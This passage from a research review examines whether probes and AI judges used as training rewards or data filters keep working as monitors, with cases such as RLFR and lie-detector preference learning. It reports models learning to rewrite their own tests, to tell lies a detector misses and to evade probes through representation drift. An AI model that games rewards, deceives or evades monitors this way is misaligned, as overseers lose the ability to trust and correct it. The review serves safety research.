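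### What does filtering do to later checks?

After a developer filters training data, a clean score from the same filter is weak evidence that the data is safe, because the developer has already removed everything the filter can detect. Any harmful examples it missed are still there. Olmo 3 learned sycophancy even from data in which no single example looked suspicious.

Filtering nevertheless puts much less pressure on the signal than a reward does. The developer computes the scores before training and never includes them in the reward, so the model gains nothing by changing its activations to score well. Under a reward, the model keeps writing new outputs, and training reinforces the ones that the probe overrates. Filtering only chooses among examples that already exist. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 of 378,000 pairs, each remaining pair's share of the data rose by about 9%, including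 any harmful pairs that the probe had missed. (The pressure rises if the developer keeps adjusting the filter until the trained model passes a check by the same probe.)

A monitor built from the same vector could miss the same things as the filter. After filtering, OLMo 2 still gave 37% as many harmful answers as before. If OLMo 2 learned these answers from pairs that the vector had ranked low, the vector may also give the answers low scores. Like any fixed probe, the vector may fit the model less well after training.

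No one appears to have published a test of whether a signal used to filter data still works as a monitor of the trained model. In the closest experiment, Bhalla and colleagues added a refusal vector to their models after each fix. The vector could still make the filtered models refuse, but one form of steering during training had weakened its effect. This is mildly encouraging, but a direction that still changes behaviour doesn't necessarily detect it well. Fel and colleagues tested detection on Olmo 3, but after training with a penalty on the sycophancy direction rather than after filtering. Related work screens outputs during reinforcement learning, where the model writes new outputs throughout training.

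Testing this properly would take two models, one trained on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. Researchers would label harmful answers from both without using the vector, then compare the share the vector detects in each at the same false positive rate. If the share is smaller in the filtered model, filtering has removed mainly the behaviour that the vector could detect. Xiao and Aranguri's models would suit the test well, because the filtered one still produces enough harmful answers to measure.

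## Can a probe serve as a training reward and still work as a monitor?

Reinforcement learning can use a probe at every training step by making its score part of the reward, whereas filtering uses one before training starts. In the best-documented case, Goodfire's RLFR, the model made fewer false claims, and the probes still caught nearly as large a share of them as before. In a much smaller experiment, a nearly perfect probe became useless within 100 training steps. The results differ partly because of how the score was used in training, but probably more because of what else the reward contained.

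### How the pressure reaches the signal

Suppose a developer wants a model to do a task without some unwanted behaviour, and has a probe for that behaviour. The simplest combined reward is

R = r − λs(h)

Here r is the task reward, s(h) is the probe's score on the activations h, and λ sets how much the probe counts. Training tries to raise the average reward over all the answers the model might give:

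average reward = Σ π(y|x) × R(y)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with y. The gradient of this sum has two parts, because changing the weights can affect both π and R:

gradient = average of R(y)∇log π(y|x) + average of ∇R(y)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each weight. The first part makes answers with high rewards more likely, and the second changes the reward that the same answer receives. Since the task reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the weights, the second part is −λ∇s(h), where ∇s(h) is the effect of the weights on the probe's score.

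Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, compute only the first part. They treat the reward as a plain number, so no gradient passes through the probe. Many also subtract the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and use the result, called the advantage, in place of R(y) in the first part. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

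Suppose a model writes four answers, and λ is 1:

| Answer | Task reward | Probe score | Advantage without the probe | Combined reward | Advantage with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A and B both complete the task, but the probe flags A. Training would reinforce both equally without the probe, but the probe's penalty makes A slightly less likely and B much more likely. A weaker penalty might not be enough. With λ = 0.5, for example, A's advantage is 0.2, so training still reinforces the flagged answer.

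Suppose B also shows the unwanted behaviour, but the probe misses it. B's advantage is still 0.7, above the 0.5 it would get without the probe. Training then pushes the model towards unwanted behaviour that the probe misses, even though no gradient has passed from the probe to the model.

A developer can instead add λs(h) to the training loss, the quantity that training lowers, and compute the gradient through the probe. In the earlier example of a probe for false claims, w was (2, 1), b was −5.5, and a claim with activation (2.5, 2) scored 1.5. The score falls fastest when the activation moves in the direction −(2, 1). Adding 0.1 times that vector changes the activation to (2.3, 1.9) and lowers the score to 1.0, although the text is the same. Training moves activations indirectly, by changing the model's weights, and it can make any weight change that produces this movement, whether or not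 the model stops making false claims.

Even policy gradient updates indirectly change a model's activations by changing its weights, so the same text can get a different probe score as training continues (representation drift). If the probe runs on the model in training, drift can give some answers higher scores than they deserve, and later updates will reinforce those answers. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model avoids this problem because a given text always gets the same score.

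### How RLFR trains a model

Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy in RLFR, published in February 2026. Their four probes for finding and correcting hallucinations already improve Gemma-3-12B-IT without training. RLFR also uses them to train the model, on about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Each step works as follows:

1. **Locate and classify claims.** Gemma writes answers, the frozen copy reads them, and the two detection probes flag claims that are hallucinations with a probability of at least 0.7.
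2. **Retract or correct.** The model in training writes 32 responses to each of about 1,000 flagged claims.
3. **Reward.** The frozen copy reads the responses, and the two reward probes score them.
4. **Update.** A policy gradient makes the better responses to each claim more likely.

Training lasted 360 steps. The reward probes estimate the probability that a response has dealt with the hallucination, so a high score is good here. The pressure still works the same way as in the penalty example.

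The reward also included checks that didn't use a probe. A frozen Gemma judged whether each response was readable and specific. Unreadable responses earned −0.2 and vague ones earned 0, whatever their probe score. Retractions earned at most about two-thirds as much as corrections, because they are easier to write. Training also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, but the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 192 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved from the original. The probes ran on a copy of the model that stayed fixed throughout training.

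### What makes up the 58%?

Goodfire advertises a 58% reduction in hallucinations. The average counts from three runs in the paper's appendix show where it comes from:

| Setup | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained Gemma with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after subtracting the hallucinations that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

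A customer who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a 10% reduction in hallucinations. That reduction is a side effect, because the reward applied only to responses to flagged claims, not to the original answers. The largest part of the total reduction comes from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. The last part is a net figure, since corrections resolved about 3.1 hallucinations per answer but also spoiled about 0.9 correct claims.

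The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections, reaches a reduction of about 31%, so reinforcement learning accounts for a little less than half of the total. Choosing the best of 32 responses to each claim adds only one or two points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the probes' training examples reached a 39% reduction in a single run, so training with the reward worked better than imitating labelled responses. In an earlier version of the project, the team rewarded Gemma with its own written grades, and the model hallucinated more.

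The reward cost much less than using Gemini as a judge. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards over the first 300 steps. They estimate that Gemini would have cost at least $344,064:

32,768 responses × 300 steps × $35 per 1,000 web searches = $344,064

This makes the probes about 90 times cheaper per response, but that figure excludes the cost of the labels needed to train them. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same price per request, the labels would cost roughly $58,000, so the probes would be five to six times cheaper on a first run. The saving grows if a developer reuses the probes.

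Goodfire also advertises no degradation on benchmarks, which is nearly right. Scores on eight of ten benchmarks changed by 0.7 points or less. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 26.3% to 27.3%, a difference of about two questions. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. That fall is small but probably not due to chance, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. The model made about as many factual claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it didn't reduce hallucinations by saying less.

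### Did the detection probes keep working?

In a shorter account of the work, Prasad and colleagues argue that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations", so the probes remained usable as monitors. The evidence differs between the detection probes and the reward probes.

The detection probes were never part of the reward. After training, the team ran them on the trained model's own activations and measured precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for the true positive rate). The paper gives no matching figures from before training, but its appendix lists how many hallucinations the model made and how many the probes caught, which is enough to calculate recall:

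| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, ordinary answers | 62% | 61% |
| Recall, answers with inserted corrections | 62% | 56% |
| Precision, ordinary answers | about 90% | 88% |
| Precision, answers with inserted corrections | about 87% | 85% |

The earlier precision figures are estimates calculated from the numbers of catches and false alarms. The same calculation almost exactly reproduces the published post-training figures, so the estimates should be close.

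On ordinary answers, the probes were almost as good as before, which is the best evidence for Goodfire's claim. Their recall fell slightly because training removed a larger share of the hallucinations they catch than of those they miss. The number caught per answer fell by about 12%, from 10.9 to 9.6, while the number missed fell by only about 7%, from 6.6 to 6.2. The gap is wider with inserted corrections, as expected when the probes determine which claims are corrected.

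Recall may have fallen because the model stopped making obvious errors and the remaining ones are harder to detect, rather than because the probes became worse at reading the model. This could happen even if the activations hadn't changed. Scoring the same answers with the activations of both the original and the trained model would distinguish between the two explanations. The team ran a test of this kind only on the reward probes.

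The detection probes are also not fully independent of the training. The team used them to select the claims the model practised on, and like the reward probes, they depend on Gemini's labels and Gemma's activations. Gemini also judged the results, as in the test with 256 corrections, though the team checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand.

### Did the reward probes keep working?

To test the reward probes, the team had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best one, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. The picked responses resolved a hallucination 55.5% and 55.3% of the time, respectively. The main text describes a test with a single random seed, but the appendix lists three, and the two rates are close for each.

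This is encouraging, but the test was unlikely to show a large difference. A single response from the trained model already succeeds 52% of the time, so even a probe that ranked responses at random would have lost only about three points. Because the test compares responses to the same claim, it also doesn't show whether a given score still means the same probability of success, which matters for a monitor with a fixed threshold.

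The probes also became less useful for choosing among the model's responses. Before training, picking the response the probes scored highest out of 32 raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. After training, doing so raised it only from 52% to 55%. The trained model's responses may be more alike, or the model may already have learned most of what the probes can distinguish.

Training also made the model more likely to abandon correct claims. When a detection probe wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original Gemma stood by it 37% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. The reward probably taught the model to change any flagged claim, because keeping the claim earned nothing, while a readable and specific correction earned at least 0.1 even if it was wrong. The reward probes could not have revealed this effect. The team found it by fact-checking the claims independently of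 the probe scores.

### What a frozen copy protects

The frozen copy protects the reward from representation drift. The reward for a given text stays the same no matter how the trained model's activations change, so the model can increase its reward only by writing different text. But the model can still find texts that the probe overrates. In the example with four answers, B would still have an advantage of 0.7.

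A frozen copy also doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on the trained model. Goodfire would rather run the probes on the trained model in deployment, because hosting a second copy doubles the number of parameters in memory. An overseer willing to pay for the second copy could keep using the frozen one, and drift would not affect the scores.

But a frozen copy receives only the trained model's text. It doesn't have the activations that produced that text, or anything the model learned during training. This is a minor problem for hallucinations, since the original Gemma has almost all the knowledge the trained one has. It would matter more for deception, where the important evidence may be a fact or strategy that the model has but leaves out of its answer. If the model learned it during training, the frozen copy may have no trace of it.

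### A near-perfect probe that failed as a reward

A Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), shows how badly a probe can fail when it is the only reward. The project used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles that require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every solution exactly. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the solution would be right. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

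They then trained the model with the probe's score as its only reward. They logged the program's verdicts but didn't use them:

| Training step | Average probe score | Average score from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

On held-out puzzles, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run, and from 29.0% to 7.3% in a second run that started from a model with less prior training. A developer who saw only the probe's score would have thought both runs were going very well. In the first run, the model was still performing well at step 20, so a short trial would not have exposed the problem either.

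By the end of training, the probe was useless as a monitor because it scored nearly every solution close to 1, although most were wrong. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this mainly to features of the writing that had accompanied correct solutions in the probe's training data. They reloaded their "frozen" copy of the model from the latest version in each round, but keeping it fixed throughout would probably not have prevented the failure, because the text itself had changed.

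Combining the probe with the program worked much better. Multiplying their scores capped the reward for a wrong solution at 0.1, however highly the probe rated it. After 100 steps, the model trained on this combined reward solved 61.1% of puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 58.3% for one trained on the program's score alone. Using the probe only to choose which four of eight solutions to train on gave 59.8%. Neither gain was statistically significant in the stricter analysis, which counted one solution per puzzle. When the reward included a reliable check, the probe did not hurt performance but added little.

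The failed runs used one tiny model and one task, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a large model would exploit a probe. But the exact check leaves no doubt about what happened in them, so they show that a probe with a high AUROC on existing outputs can still be unsafe as a reward.

### Penalizing a "shortcut" direction

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used an internal signal to counter reward hacking. They trained small models on programming problems and let the models edit the tests that determined the reward. Without intervention, the models learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problems.

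To get the signal, they averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure and the other described doing the job properly, and none of them concerned programming. The resulting direction separated hacked from honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.97. During training, they calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which a solution's score exceeded the group average, and penalized only solutions above the average. They tried two forms:

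subtracting: new reward = r − αz

multiplying: new reward = r × (1 − ασ(z))

Here σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. A solution that passes the tests earns 3.5, and one that runs but fails them earns 0.5. For a hacked solution with z = 1, subtracting with α = 2 leaves a reward of 1.5, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Multiplying leaves about 0.9 with α = 1 and −1.6 with α = 2. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 in the multiplying form cut the hacking rate of one model, Phi-4-mini, from 84% to 25%.

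With α = 2, the main results were:

| Training method | Phi-4-mini, hacking rate | Llama-3.2-3B, hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Subtracting | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Multiplying | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The multiplying form removes the whole reward from any solution above the group average, even an honest one. Still, Phi-4-mini solved almost as many problems with the penalty (15.0%) as without it (15.2%) when it could not edit the tests during training. The penalty also cut hacking from about 75–79% to 16–18% in two Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

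These results are good evidence that an internal signal can reduce a behaviour, because the researchers could see directly whether a model had rewritten the tests. They are weak evidence that the signal still works for monitoring afterwards. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly moved during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original (1 means the same direction), but the models they compared were trained without the penalty. An overseer would need to know whether the direction still detects the 15 to 25% of solutions that remain hacked after training with the penalty, and this is an open question.

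### Why did one probe survive and another fail?

The three experiments differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | RLFR | Shortcut penalty | Stanford project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 12 billion parameters | 8 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Rest of the reward | Checks of readability and specificity | Tests that the model can edit | Nothing |
| Where the signal comes from | Frozen copy | Model in training | Copy reloaded each round |
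| Steps | 360 | 200 | 100 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The stronger KL penalty may have helped RLFR, but it can't fully explain its success, because the shortcut penalty worked with the same KL weight as the failed project. A more likely reason is that RLFR gave the model an easy and honest way to score well. For example, a model can retract a wrong date without knowing the right one. By step 60, Gemma was properly retracting about half of the hallucinations the probes caught and correcting fewer than 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model often couldn't find the right answer, and admitting failure earned nothing extra. It was easier to write solutions that the probe overrated than to get better at arithmetic.

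This is a guess from three studies, none of which varied this factor while keeping the others fixed. But it suggests that RLFR was a fairly gentle test of whether a monitor survives training. The trained model also stayed close to the original. On factual claims, the average KL divergence between their predictions was below 0.02 per token, about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time.

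Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization could change the result and that the safeguard needs more study. The Stanford run supports their caution, since its first 20 steps looked harmless too. Goodfire has since reproduced RLFR on its Silico platform, which makes a fluke less likely. It would be stronger evidence if an outside group reproduced the result and measured recall before and after a much longer run.

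Goodfire's experience beyond RLFR is mixed. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the company has successfully shaped rewards in models with up to a trillion parameters, but that in its tests "sometimes it evades the probe, and sometimes it doesn't". Balsam suspects that such methods might hold up under DPO but fail in very long reinforcement learning runs. Given current knowledge, Balsam thinks it would be a bad idea to use them on properties critical to alignment, such as deception.

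## What happens when the reward depends on a detector of lying or cheating?

Nothing else in RLFR's reward favoured false claims, so the probes had no competing incentive to outweigh. A detector of lying or cheating usually has one, because a lie that pleases the user, or a program that fakes its own test results, can receive a higher reward than honest work when the detector misses it. Concern about undetected cheating predates probe-based rewards. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalizing a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating can remove the signs without stopping the cheating.

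### A lie detector that helps to label data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a developer with two kinds of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer to a truthful one unless something alerts them to the deception. Expensive labellers always notice it, but they cost too much to read everything. So they label a small part of the data, and the developer trains a probe on those labels. The expensive labellers then review only the answers that the probe flags.

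The researchers used a fixed rule to simulate the labellers and built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has background information, a question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the background says an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Deceptive answers always contradict the background directly, so there is little doubt about which answer is the lie.

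The probe was a linear classifier on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples. Its AUROC was 0.993, against 0.903 for a detector built on sparse autoencoder features. For the rest of the data, the rewards were:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

A standard formula turns these rewards into simulated preferences between the two answers:

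chance of preferring the lie = e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

Labellers therefore prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match its own formula and rewards.)

If the probe catches a share t of all lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t. This is less than the reward for the truth when t is above one third, and nearly all the detectors in the study caught well over a third of lies. With those detectors, a model that lied without regard to the probe would earn less reward than an honest one. To earn more, it would have to tell lies that the probe mostly misses.

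### Why exploration matters

Cundy and Gleave trained models with DPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers. GRPO is a policy gradient method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and each answer's reward is compared with their average. These new answers have no labels, so GRPO needs a reward model trained to predict what the labels would have been. The probe isn't used after the labelling, but the reward model can learn the probe's blind spots from the labels.

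| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to over 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates.

A small example shows why the methods differ so much. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes six truthful answers, one lie that the detector would flag and one that it would miss. If the reward model predicts the rewards correctly, the average is 0.875. Each truthful answer is 0.125 above the average and the missed lie is 1.125 above it, so training pushes nine times as hard towards that lie as towards any one truthful answer. Similar lies become more common in the next round. Once seven of the eight answers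 are missed lies, the average is 1.875, and training makes the remaining truthful answer less likely.

DPO has no such feedback loop. The model sees one lie per prompt, which another model wrote in advance, and never finds out what reward a different lie would have earned. It can still learn that labellers often prefer lies. If it simply matched their preferences, a detector with a true positive rate of 82% would lead to about 23% deceptive answers:

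0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 73% ≈ 23%

The actual rate was 15%. Cundy and Gleave conclude that DPO learns that the labels generally favor lies, but may be largely unable to learn which lies the detector misses. This fits Balsam's suspicion that signals may survive DPO better than they survive long reinforcement learning runs. But GRPO usually produces better models, so a company that chose DPO for this reason would probably get a somewhat worse model.

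### Sensitive detectors and the KL penalty

A more sensitive detector lowers the expected reward for lying and leaves fewer undetected lies in the reward model's training data. At a true positive rate of 95%, only one in twenty lies in that data goes undetected and gets a reward of 2. Cundy and Gleave also tried a stronger reward model, which learned from the numerical rewards instead of the noisier preferences, and it led to more deception with the same detector. Larger developers have better reward models, so they may need more sensitive detectors.

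The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68% and the penalty weight was below 0.05, around 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies. Raising the weight reduced deception towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 91%, the weight made much less difference.

A KL penalty can only do this if the reference model is honest. Here the reference was Llama after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and it rarely lied. A dishonest reference would have pulled the model towards lying. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that large developers would accept a penalty this strong, since recent training recipes use smaller and smaller ones. Lambert notes that some use none.

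The evidence comes from one dataset in which the background determines what is true. Llama was already fairly honest before the experiment, and some conditions had only two seeds. The researchers also trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, although models of all three sizes ended up mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies.

### Why would a company take the risk?

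A detector saves the most labelling when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of ten million answers are lies. Finding 3,000 of them to train a probe takes about 300,000 expensive labels. If the probe then catches 80% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, it flags 80,000 lies and 99,000 truthful answers, and labelling those brings the total to 479,000 labels. Using the same number of labels on random checks would catch fewer than 5% of the lies. The average reward for lying would be 1.86 with random checks and −0.4 with the probe, compared with 1 for telling the truth.

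In the experiment, half the answers were lies, and the advantage was smaller. Even without a detector, assigning the same 54,600 labels at random among 120,000 answers would have caught 45.5% of lies and made careless lying earn less reward than honesty.

Cundy and Gleave also tested a scheme in which nobody reviews the flags and every flagged answer, true or false, gets −1. Skipping the review would save 48,600 of those labels. The results were similar for true positive rates up to about 90%, but above that deception started to rise again. Catching nearly every lie required a low threshold, which also flagged many truthful answers. Those answers gave the reward model extra examples of what triggers the probe rather than of what is false. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive run contributed to the rise, but they suggest that a more sensitive probe may not always be safer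 if nobody checks its false alarms.

### Why a lower threshold would still catch many lies

In the run with 93% deceptive answers, almost every answer scored below the labelling threshold. Many still scored far above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them.

The reward explains this pattern. One of the study's detectors, with a true positive rate of about 80%, had a threshold of 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lie scoring 0.99 passes this detector and earns a reward of 2, the same as a lie scoring 0.01. Training therefore rewards the model for getting below the threshold, but not for lowering the score further. If the reward instead fell steadily as the score rose, training would continue to favor lower scores.

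Whether the lower threshold is practical depends on how often the model lies. Suppose that at this threshold the detector catches 80% of lies and flags 10% of truthful answers. Then 99% of its flags would be correct for the model that lies 93% of the time, but only about 59% would be correct for the DPO model that lies 15% of the time.

All these scores come from the original model's activations, as they would with a frozen copy. The finding therefore provides little evidence about a monitor that reads the trained model's own activations, which can also change.

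### When the probe reads the model in training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, published in November, tested the harder case. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, each with a flaw that allows reward hacking:

| Task | Intended reward | How the model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
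| Medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer | Earn 0.5 by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, detail and quality | Invent facts, because detail counts double |

Every condition had ten runs with different random seeds, and the model wrote no reasoning before its answers. Without a monitor, the model ended up cheating in all ten runs on the programming problems.

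To detect cheating on programming problems, the researchers used a probe trained on other kinds of deception. On labelled programming answers, it had an AUROC of 0.84. At the chosen threshold, it caught 51% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the others. The researchers then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for every flagged answer. Most training runs still produced models that cheated, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

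To find out why, Wong and colleagues measured representation drift:

drift = probe score with the trained model's activations − probe score of the same text with the original model's activations

The probe's score drifted by an average of −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12) on a scale from 0 to 1. After a drift of this size, a cheating answer that scored 0.60 with the original model would score 0.36. This is below the threshold of 0.48, so the probe would no longer flag it.

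In every run, the model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the beginning. The activations shifted only once cheating was already common, so the drift was not what let it start. A frozen copy of the model would have kept the drift from affecting the scores, but the probe would still have missed those early kinds of cheating.

In these runs, a large drift accompanied an ordinary penalty, even though no gradient passed through the probe. This is a warning for developers who assume that a probe is at risk only when they train through it.

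### A probe that stopped the cheating and still drifted

Wong and colleagues also built a more specialized probe using programming answers from three of their unmonitored runs. It had an AUROC of 0.983. They used it as a penalty in new runs with the same three seeds, which mainly set the order of training problems, and in seven runs with other seeds.

The probe suppressed cheating in both groups. There was no drift with the same seeds, but with the other seeds the drift was −0.32, as bad as with the general deception probe, even though cheating was suppressed.

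These seven runs look like a success for a company that only wants a model that doesn't cheat. An overseer would be worse off, because the probe now gives lower scores to the same text and could miss later cheating. Repeating the exact runs that supplied the probe's training data avoided this drift in scores, but Wong and colleagues think that would be too expensive for most large training runs.

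### Errors with a pattern do more harm

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating and preserved programming skill at least as well as real probes and judges of similar or higher accuracy.

Their errors follow no pattern, so a model can't learn to produce the answers they miss. It can only respond to the average reward. With 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3, a successful cheat earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 3.5 otherwise:

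0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and has a 10% chance of a wrong flag:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so a poor monitor can still favor cheating even when its errors are random. But if a real monitor with 90% accuracy always misses one kind of cheating, that kind earns 3.5 every time.

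Companies usually choose monitors by comparing error rates on a fixed set of examples, but these rates don't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in one kind of output. In the study, four language model judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the smaller Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen and hurt GLM.

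### Penalties or screening?

A developer can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, which is called screening. Suppose the model writes four programs for the same problem:

| Program | Reward before monitoring | Advantage with a penalty of 3 | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Incorrect | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Cheats and gets flagged | 3.5 | −1.5 | Dropped |
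| Cheats and gets missed | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

Penalizing flagged programs and screening them out both reinforce the cheating that the monitor misses. But under the penalty, if two programs both cheat and differ only in whether the monitor caught them, the caught one gets three points less reward. Over many examples, the model learns from that difference what the monitor detects. It learns much less about this under screening, because flagged programs have no effect on the update.

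In Wong and colleagues' experiments, screening with a probe completely prevented representation drift, but some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with a language model judge did not help.

The researchers then varied the monitor's share of the total reward by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold, and whether the penalty grew with the score. When that share was larger, fewer runs ended in cheating or collapse (r = −0.65), but the probe drifted more (r = −0.24, a weak relationship). Light penalties didn't stop the cheating at all. With the heaviest penalty that grew with the score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers, which Wong and colleagues attribute to drift.

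Screening can increase the share of cheating in a batch when a monitor flags too many honest answers. If the monitor misses 20 cheats among 256 answers, they make up 8% of the batch, but if it also drops 200 of the other answers, they make up 36% of what is left. The team had already seen cheating take over a run this way in an earlier study.

Some developers already try to keep a monitor from becoming a training target. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a classifier "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring", according to a statement quoted in *anthropic has some alignment problems*. Both screening and a monitor whose flags only alert staff would fit that description.

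### Easier problems and lower thresholds

One guess was that RLFR's probes stayed accurate partly because the model had an easy, honest way to earn a reward. Wong and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing only the difficulty of the programming problems. On the standard set, where the original model solved 20% of problems, the model cheated in every unmonitored run. On an easier set, where the original model solved 49%, cheating occurred in only 60% of unmonitored runs and started about 70 steps later. Easier problems also reduced cheating in runs with a monitor. These results show that honest success makes cheating less likely, but not that it keeps a probe accurate.

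They then combined easier problems with lower thresholds on the other two tasks, and added either screening for probes or a more capable judge. On medical questions, the improved probe set-up cut cheating by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut cheating by 23.2 points without lowering performance. Both reduced cheating to the level of models trained without the flawed reward.

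The medical probe's improvement came with many more false alarms. On labelled examples, lowering its threshold from 0.98 to 0.93 raised the share of cheating answers it caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of acceptable answers it flagged from 10% to 48%. A developer can discard half the good answers during training and generate more, but a monitor with this many false alarms would be close to useless in a finished product.

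On biographies, the improved judge cut cheating by 86.2 points, while the improved probe cut it by only about 9. The probe had detected 68% of the cheating in labelled examples but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training. It was weak to begin with. Its AUROC was 0.68 on this task, compared with 0.94 for RLFR's main hallucination probe on its own validation data. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against rewards based on good hallucination probes.

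### Do monitors that nobody trained against still work?

A developer might train against one judge and keep others in reserve. Wong and colleagues checked this on three runs in which the Qwen judge supplied the penalty. They had three other judges, none of which had influenced the training, assess the same outputs:

| Judge | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
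| Qwen3 235B, used in training | −43 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −34 | −50 to −19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −33 | −51 to −14 |
| GLM 5.1 | −30 | −48 to −12 |

The reserve judges lost 70 to 79% as much accuracy as the judge used in the reward. The intervals are wide because there were only three runs, but none includes zero. The online post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* also reports tentative evidence that other monitors can degrade when one does.

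These judges came from different companies but evidently weren't independent. All four used the same prompt, and language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many weaknesses. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up. Even so, a developer can't assume that a monitor is sound just because it was never part of the reward. In the programming task, the researchers could measure the damage only because they could run the real tests, a held-out check that doesn't depend on any monitor, and many of the behaviours that worry overseers have no such test.

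### Why did the pilot look so much better?

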